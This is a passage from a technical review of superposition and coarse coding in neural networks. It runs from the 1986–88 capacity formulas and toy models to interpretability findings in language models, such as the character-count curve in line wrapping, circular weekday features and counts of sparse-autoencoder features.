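Olah, one of the leaders of the toy-model work, argues in his 2023 note that "distributed representation" covers two competing strategies. In *composition*, a network has separate features, such as colour and shape, and combines them freely. In *superposition*, it represents more features than it has units.

The argument rests on a limit of on/off units. N of them have 2^N states, which can represent at most N features that combine freely, or up to 2^N features that never occur together. Composition and superposition are two uses of the same states. When features are sparse, most combinations never occur, so the network can use the states those combinations would have taken to represent more features.

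The 1988 formula covers the cases between the extremes. With 1,000 random-receptor units and a 1 per cent chance of a ghost, it allows about 10^14 symbols if ten may be present at once, about a million if 20 may be, and only about 100 if 40 may be. A local code with the same number of units could represent 1,000 symbols in any combination. Olah remarks that the toy-model paper explores this tradeoff in terms of sparsity. He doesn't claim that the distinction is new, and he asks readers to tell him of earlier versions.

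Hinton and colleagues had the counting condition at both ends in 1986, but they did not draw Olah's conclusion from it. They presented generalization and efficiency as two virtues of one kind of representation, whereas Olah argues that they come from different strategies. A network generalizes from one red object to another because it composes separate features, and it saves units because it superposes features that seldom occur together, so more of one usually means less of the other.

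Rosenfeld and Touretzky came closest to this when they wrote that the past-tense network's structure reduces its capacity somewhat but in return helps it generalize to new verbs. This is a tradeoff between the same two benefits, but they saw it as a drawback of structure in a particular memory, not as a general rule.

### What later theory has changed

The limit from compressed sensing applies to any method of recovering the features, including long searches. A toy network recovers each feature with only one weighted sum and one ReLU, which Elhage and colleagues said made it much weaker. Results from 2026 show how much this restriction matters.

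Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved a minimum of (k²/log k) log(α/k) for weighted sums that must work on every possible set of k features. This minimum grows much faster than the 1988 formula. At a fixed density, k grows with the repertoire, so the minimum eventually eliminates any saving. The table compares the two at a density of 0.1 per cent. The last column leaves out the constant in the bound, so only the trend is meaningful.

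| Repertoire α | Features present k | Features per unit, rare ghosts allowed | Features per unit, every set readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 | 25 | 22 |
| 200,000 | 200 | 22 | 4 |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 19 | 0.6 |

Elhage and colleagues had asked whether superposition would disappear in large enough networks. If the network has to be right about every combination of features, then beyond some size it gains nothing from superposition unless the features also become sparser. If occasional errors are acceptable, superposition remains worthwhile at any size. The toy models belong to the second case because training reduces their average error.

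For random sets of features and the same kind of readout as the toy model, the condition that Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues proved gives roughly a third as many features per unit as the 1988 formula. The toy paper's limit could not be used to show that such a simple readout is enough.

The gap between typical and worst cases may also be relevant to *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In the toy models, vulnerability to small alterations rose more than threefold as superposition appeared, and closely followed the number of features per unit. An attacker can look for a direction in which many small overlaps add up, which rarely happens with ordinary inputs. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks is due to superposition.

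Theory has also made the geometry look less special in one respect, because regular shapes are not needed to keep the average interference low. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó proved a minimum for this average, and antipodal pairs reach it exactly. With 60 features in 30 units, the minimum is 1/59, which antipodal pairs reach because each feature interferes at full strength with one of the other 59 and not at all with the rest. But the random codes in their tests also came very close to the minimum. Antipodal pairs do have the advantage of concentrating all of a feature's interference on one other feature and making it negative, so that the ReLU removes it whenever only one of the two is present.

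Elhage and colleagues noticed that the features' shares of a dimension seem to add up to the number of dimensions when the packing is efficient. In a comment in the later version of the toy-model paper, Fred Zhang pointed out that the shares then match *leverage scores*, a standard quantity in linear algebra that measures how much each row contributes to a table of numbers. Leverage scores always add up to the number of independent dimensions, so the rule holds for any code whose patterns are evenly spread, whether or not they form polygons.

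Theory has most changed our understanding of computation in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 units to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. When features were always present, each unit served a single feature, but when each feature was present only 0.1 per cent of the time, every unit served many. They concluded that networks can compute on features in superposition as well as store them, but left open how general this was. Adler and Shavit's bounds now show that a layer can compute far fewer features than it can store. The 1988 formulas count only what a memory can hold, so they are of little use for estimating how many features a network can compute with.

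## Do trained networks form codes of this kind?

The 1986 word network did not need to share its units, and the toy models learned artificial features, so neither shows what a network learns when it must share units on an ordinary task.

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) wanted to explain why some neurons in the cortex respond to one kind of thing and almost nothing else. They trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back on one another so that activity can persist, to hold several words at once over the same units. Some units came to stand for a single letter or word, and more did so when the network had to overlay more patterns. They attribute this to the *superposition catastrophe*, in which several distributed patterns are active together and the blend no longer reveals which ones produced it. The six-unit symbol memory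 had the same problem. "Superposition" here means overlaying patterns at one moment, whether or not there are more features than dimensions.

### Networks that remember lists of words

In the follow-up *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues asked whether such networks can also cope with new words. Each word had three letters, one from each of three sets of ten, so there were 1,000 possible words. The network had 30 input, 200 hidden and 30 output units. It received up to nine words in turn and had to repeat them in order. One version learned a vocabulary of 30 words and another learned 300. Two more learned the same vocabularies one word at a time.

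To find out what the hidden units had learned, Bowers and colleagues compared each unit's activity for words with a given letter to its activity for words without it. The unit's selectivity for that letter is the smallest gap between the two groups. A score of 1 means the unit is fully on for every word with the letter and off for every other word.

| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Units with selectivity of 0.5 or more |
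|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists of up to nine | 30 | Almost none | 0 |
| Lists of up to nine | 300 | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

Bowers and colleagues repeated the simulations five times, and selective units again appeared only in the last condition, averaging 12.4 per network. They also tested whether difficult training alone could produce such units. A network with only ten hidden units needed ten million trials to learn single words, but none of its units became selective.

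Their explanation starts from an argument by Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut, who built the original version of the network in 2006. Botvinick and Plaut accepted that blends of distributed patterns can be ambiguous, but argued that a network can learn to favour the lists that are most likely given its training. This works with 30 words, although the network then turns new words into familiar ones. With 300 words, too many lists fit each blend, so the network gives letters their own units and can then handle new words without trouble. A rough count of information fits this account, since specifying six different words in order takes about 29 bits with a vocabulary of 30 and about 49 bits with a vocabulary of 300.

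Letter density may partly explain why selective units formed. A given letter appears in 10 per cent of single words but in about 47 per cent of six-word lists. By the information argument of 1986, coarse coding has no advantage at that density, and the toy models also give dense features their own dimensions. But density can't be the whole explanation, because it was the same in the lists drawn from 30 words, where no selective units formed. Only 30 of the 1,000 letter combinations occurred in that condition, and the network could rely on this.

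### What the selective units do

A unit that responds to one letter need not be the only unit that represents it. Bowers and colleagues removed selective units one at a time from the network that had learned lists from 300 words. Each removal hardly affected recall of words without the unit's letter, but the network failed on words with the letter 25 per cent of the time on average. The effect varied greatly between units. Removing one unit for "i" made the network fail on every word with an "i", while removing another, with a selectivity of 0.99, did no harm. The network still recalled words with "x" after losing its only selective unit for that letter, so it must have had a second, distributed code for "x".

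Their figures for single units also show that the most selective units were the least necessary. Removing one of the 14 units with a score of at least 0.5 caused an average of about 16 per cent of the relevant words to fail, compared with 33 per cent for the 15 units with lower positive scores.

The code was also not sparse. About 14 per cent of the hidden units were more than half active for a given word, compared with 20 per cent in the network that had learned lists from 30 words. Bowers and colleagues therefore distinguish selectivity (how many things activate one unit) from sparseness (how many units one thing activates). The two are closely linked in a symbol memory of the 1988 kind, because every unit is there to take part in patterns.

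Defenders of distributed codes have replied that such recordings cannot distinguish local from distributed codes. Most theories of local codes also assume that each unit has several copies and responds partially to similar things, so both kinds of theory predict that one input activates many units and that one unit responds to many inputs. Plaut and McClelland had explained selective-looking units differently, proposing that networks use sparser codes when the mapping they have to learn is more arbitrary.

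Martin's (2021) thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, tested both explanations. Increasing the potential for a superposition catastrophe did not produce more highly selective units, which is evidence against the 2014 account. When Martin scrambled the labels of more classes of handwritten digits, the average unit responded to fewer items, as Plaut and McClelland had claimed, but selectivity for classes also fell. One network with nine working hidden units sorted artificial data into ten classes without error, although four of the classes were not the preferred class of any unit. It must have recognised them from the intermediate activity of several units. Martin also found that the class for which a unit mattered most was rarely the class it was most selective for.

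Distributed codes thus form readily in training, but this alone is weak support for coarse coding. Bowers's networks had 200 hidden units for 30 letters, so units were not scarce. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on interpretability, lists ways a unit can respond to several features even when the network has enough dimensions. For example, the features may lie along perpendicular directions that do not line up with the units, and 200 units leave ample room for 30 such directions. To support coarse coding specifically, an experiment has to show broad, overlapping fields that together identify a feature more precisely than any one of them does.

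### Counting characters

The closest match so far comes from a language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, without the page layout. To break lines correctly, it has to count the characters since the last break, infer the line width and determine whether the next word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability.

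Gurnee and colleagues looked for the character count with a *sparse dictionary*, a set of directions learned by a second network, such as a *sparse autoencoder*. The second network is trained to rebuild a layer's activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers usually call these directions features, although they may not be the network's own features. In a dictionary of ten million, Gurnee and colleagues found ten whose activity rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. For instance, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. At most counts two of them were active together, and the ranges were wider at higher counts.

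Ten broad fields therefore cover 150 values. By the 1986 edge count, ten on-off fields on a line have 20 edges, which would divide the range into steps of seven or eight characters. The dictionary features are graded, so the relative strength of two neighbours can indicate a count between those steps. Gurnee and colleagues closely reconstructed the model's average activity for each of the 150 counts from the ten features alone. Activity on single tokens is noisier, and a set of readouts they trained to predict the count had a typical error of about five characters.

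The average activity for the 150 counts traces a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of its variance. Deleting those dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break, which shows that the model uses this curve. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activity representing a count of 42 with the average for other counts, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break.

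The advantage that Hinton and colleagues derived for broad fields vanishes when a feature varies in only one dimension, so it cannot explain this code. Gurnee and colleagues offer a different reason. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Placing all the counts along a single direction would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart unless activity were enormously stronger for 150 than for 1. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbours distinct without such a large range of activity.

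Because there is little room, features of the same family interfere with one another. The patterns for neighbouring counts are similar, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts further apart still are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The regular shapes in the toy models resemble arrangements of points that only repel one another. Adding attraction between neighbours, which is needed to represent an ordered quantity such as a count, turns the arrangement into a rippled curve.

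Several broadly tuned elements also combine to measure how much of the line is left. These are *attention heads*, which compare the current token with earlier ones and copy information from those that match. Each head rotates the curve for the character count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a certain offset, and the match is strong when the end of the line is near. One head gives almost the same output with five characters left as with 17, just as a single bell-shaped tuning curve gives the same response to two different values. The outputs of other heads change most over different ranges of distance, and the sum of three heads' outputs separates all the distances.

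This is evidence for coarse coding in Hinton's sense, because the fields are broad and overlapping, and together they give finer resolution than any one of them. The code also stays within the limit on crowding, because only one character count is present at a time and the model represents the line width along mostly different directions. The main difference from the 1986 scheme is that the broad elements are directions in a layer's activity, identified by the dictionary, rather than single units.

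A replication suggests that the finding is not limited to one model. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-wrapping test on openly available models and also reports dictionary features with hill-shaped tuning curves for position.

### Days of the week in a circle

Other ordered quantities form curves too. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They called such a feature *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. They grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by similarity, rebuilt the activity from one group at a time and inspected the result. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a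 circle. The days and months also formed circles in the larger Mistral 7B.

Engels and colleagues then asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. Their experiments altering the circles inside these two models indicated that the models use the circles to work out the answers. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about as many as random guessing would give. It has the circles but cannot do this arithmetic with them, so it is another case in which a feature can be read from a network that does not use it for a given computation.

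Circles save dimensions, since two hold seven days or twelve months, but features that occupy several dimensions also leave less room for others. Among one-dimensional features, the number of directions that overlap by no more than t can grow as e^(CNt²), where C is a constant. If every feature may occupy up to D dimensions, Engels and colleagues can guarantee only

(1/D) e^(CNt²/D²).

For D = 2 the exponent falls to 1/4. They regard this as a worst case, because most features probably need only one dimension, and they expect a network to use more than one only for features that require it.

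As in a coarse code, neighbouring days have similar patterns. But two coordinates that each rise and fall once a week are enough to describe a circle, so the geometry doesn't show that local, overlapping fields tile it. The result supports shared dimensions and meaningful overlap in general, but coarse coding only indirectly. Gurnee and colleagues review later work with a closer link to coarse coding. Modell and colleagues found that colours arranged by hue, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century lie on curves shaped like the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues' simulation produces the same shape when it is limited to three dimensions.

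### Features as sets of units

Counts and days have an order, so they correspond to Hinton's feature spaces. A network would correspond to a symbol memory if it represented each unrelated feature with a different set of units and let the sets overlap. The toy network that represented each of ten features with a different pair of units did this, but it only had to reproduce the features.

Adler and Shavit, whose bounds on computation apply to any such network, took up the idea with Dan Alistarh in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025). They trained small networks to compute Boolean expressions, which combine on-off inputs with AND and OR, and then examined the signs of the weights rather than the neurons' activity. They propose that inputs that have to be combined share a set of neurons, called a feature channel. Channels overlap, so a single neuron looks polysemantic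 even though the sets are distinct. Feature channels are much closer to Rosenfeld and Touretzky's patterns than to directions in a space, and the proposal fits the small networks in the paper. Because the expressions were known, the sets were much easier to find than they would be in a language model.

### Features per dimension

None of these studies gives the number of features a whole layer holds. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) proposes a way to measure it.

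1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activity of a layer with N units.
2. For each feature i in its dictionary, add up the feature's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all features. This gives the feature's share, pᵢ.
3. Calculate the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and from it the number of *effective features*, F = e^H.
4. Divide F by N.

If five features have equal shares, F is 5, and the ratio in a layer of two units is 2.5. F is lower when the shares are uneven. With four features whose shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, F is about 2.6.

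In toy models, where the true features are known, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the actual degree of superposition. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the ratio did not exceed 1, probably because their inputs are not sparse. This fits the predictions of both the coarse-coding papers and the toy models. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the ratio peaked in the early layers and then declined. Bereska and colleagues also tested the suggestion that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. Training image classifiers to resist such attacks sometimes increased the number of effective features, mainly where the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, which counts against the simple version of the suggestion.

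F is closer to a weighted size of the repertoire than to capacity as Rosenfeld and Touretzky defined it. A thousand equally used features give F = 1,000 whether one or a hundred are present at a time, but a coarse code needs many more units when a hundred are present.

The best-known counts for a large model come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). They trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In each, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. Some features in each dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in ten million tokens. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, applies the 1988 formula for random receptors to the live features, assuming 300 present at once and a 1 per cent chance of a ghost.

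| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features | Units by the 1988 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 15,000 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 15,800 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 17,000 |

By the formula, eleven times as many features would need only 13 per cent more units, but the formula is a rough guide to a layer with graded activity. Anthropic has not published the size of the model, so nobody outside the company can convert these counts into features per dimension. Templeton and colleagues say their set of features is incomplete, and even their best reconstruction left some of the variance in the layer's activity unexplained.

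### The true features are unknown

A deeper objection to all such counts is that nobody knows what the features of a real network are. Researchers choose how large a dictionary to train on a language model, and the table shows that larger dictionaries have more live features. A larger dictionary may be finding rarer features, but it may also be splitting one feature into several, which Shi and colleagues list among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. They also describe a more troubling result by Korznikov and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well on several standard tests as fully trained ones. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the directions are features of the network.

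Even for the character count, which researchers understand well, the number of features per dimension depends heavily on what counts as a feature. One could count a single varying feature, ten dictionary features or 150 distinguishable values in the same six dimensions, which gives about 0.17, 1.7 or 25 features per dimension. In Hinton and colleagues' terms, the single feature describes the feature space, the ten broad fields act as the units, and the 150 values are the repertoire. Elhage and colleagues' ratio, however, requires a list of separate features, which a continuous quantity does not supply.

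Comparing networks avoids some of the difficulty. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) considered two networks that hold the same α features in N units each, but with unrelated random patterns. They proved that standard measures of similarity give a score of about N/α when α is much larger than N. With 1,000 units and 10,000 features, the score is about 0.09, although the two networks represent the same features. If features in trained networks share units in this way, comparing the features that sparse autoencoders recover should reveal more similarity than comparing raw activity. Liu and colleagues found this in trained vision and language models. This is evidence for shared units in general, not for broad tuning in particular, because the theory assumes only that features outnumber units and holds for any pattern of weights.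 The evidence also still depends on sparse autoencoders.

Researchers don't need the dictionary when they know the variable in advance. The characters in a line are easy to count, so Gurnee and colleagues could average the model's activity for each count, find the curve directly and check the ten features against it. Such checks matter because T-Tech found that automatically generated descriptions of dictionary features often missed the features' role in counting. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that this approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts with no obvious scale for measuring them.
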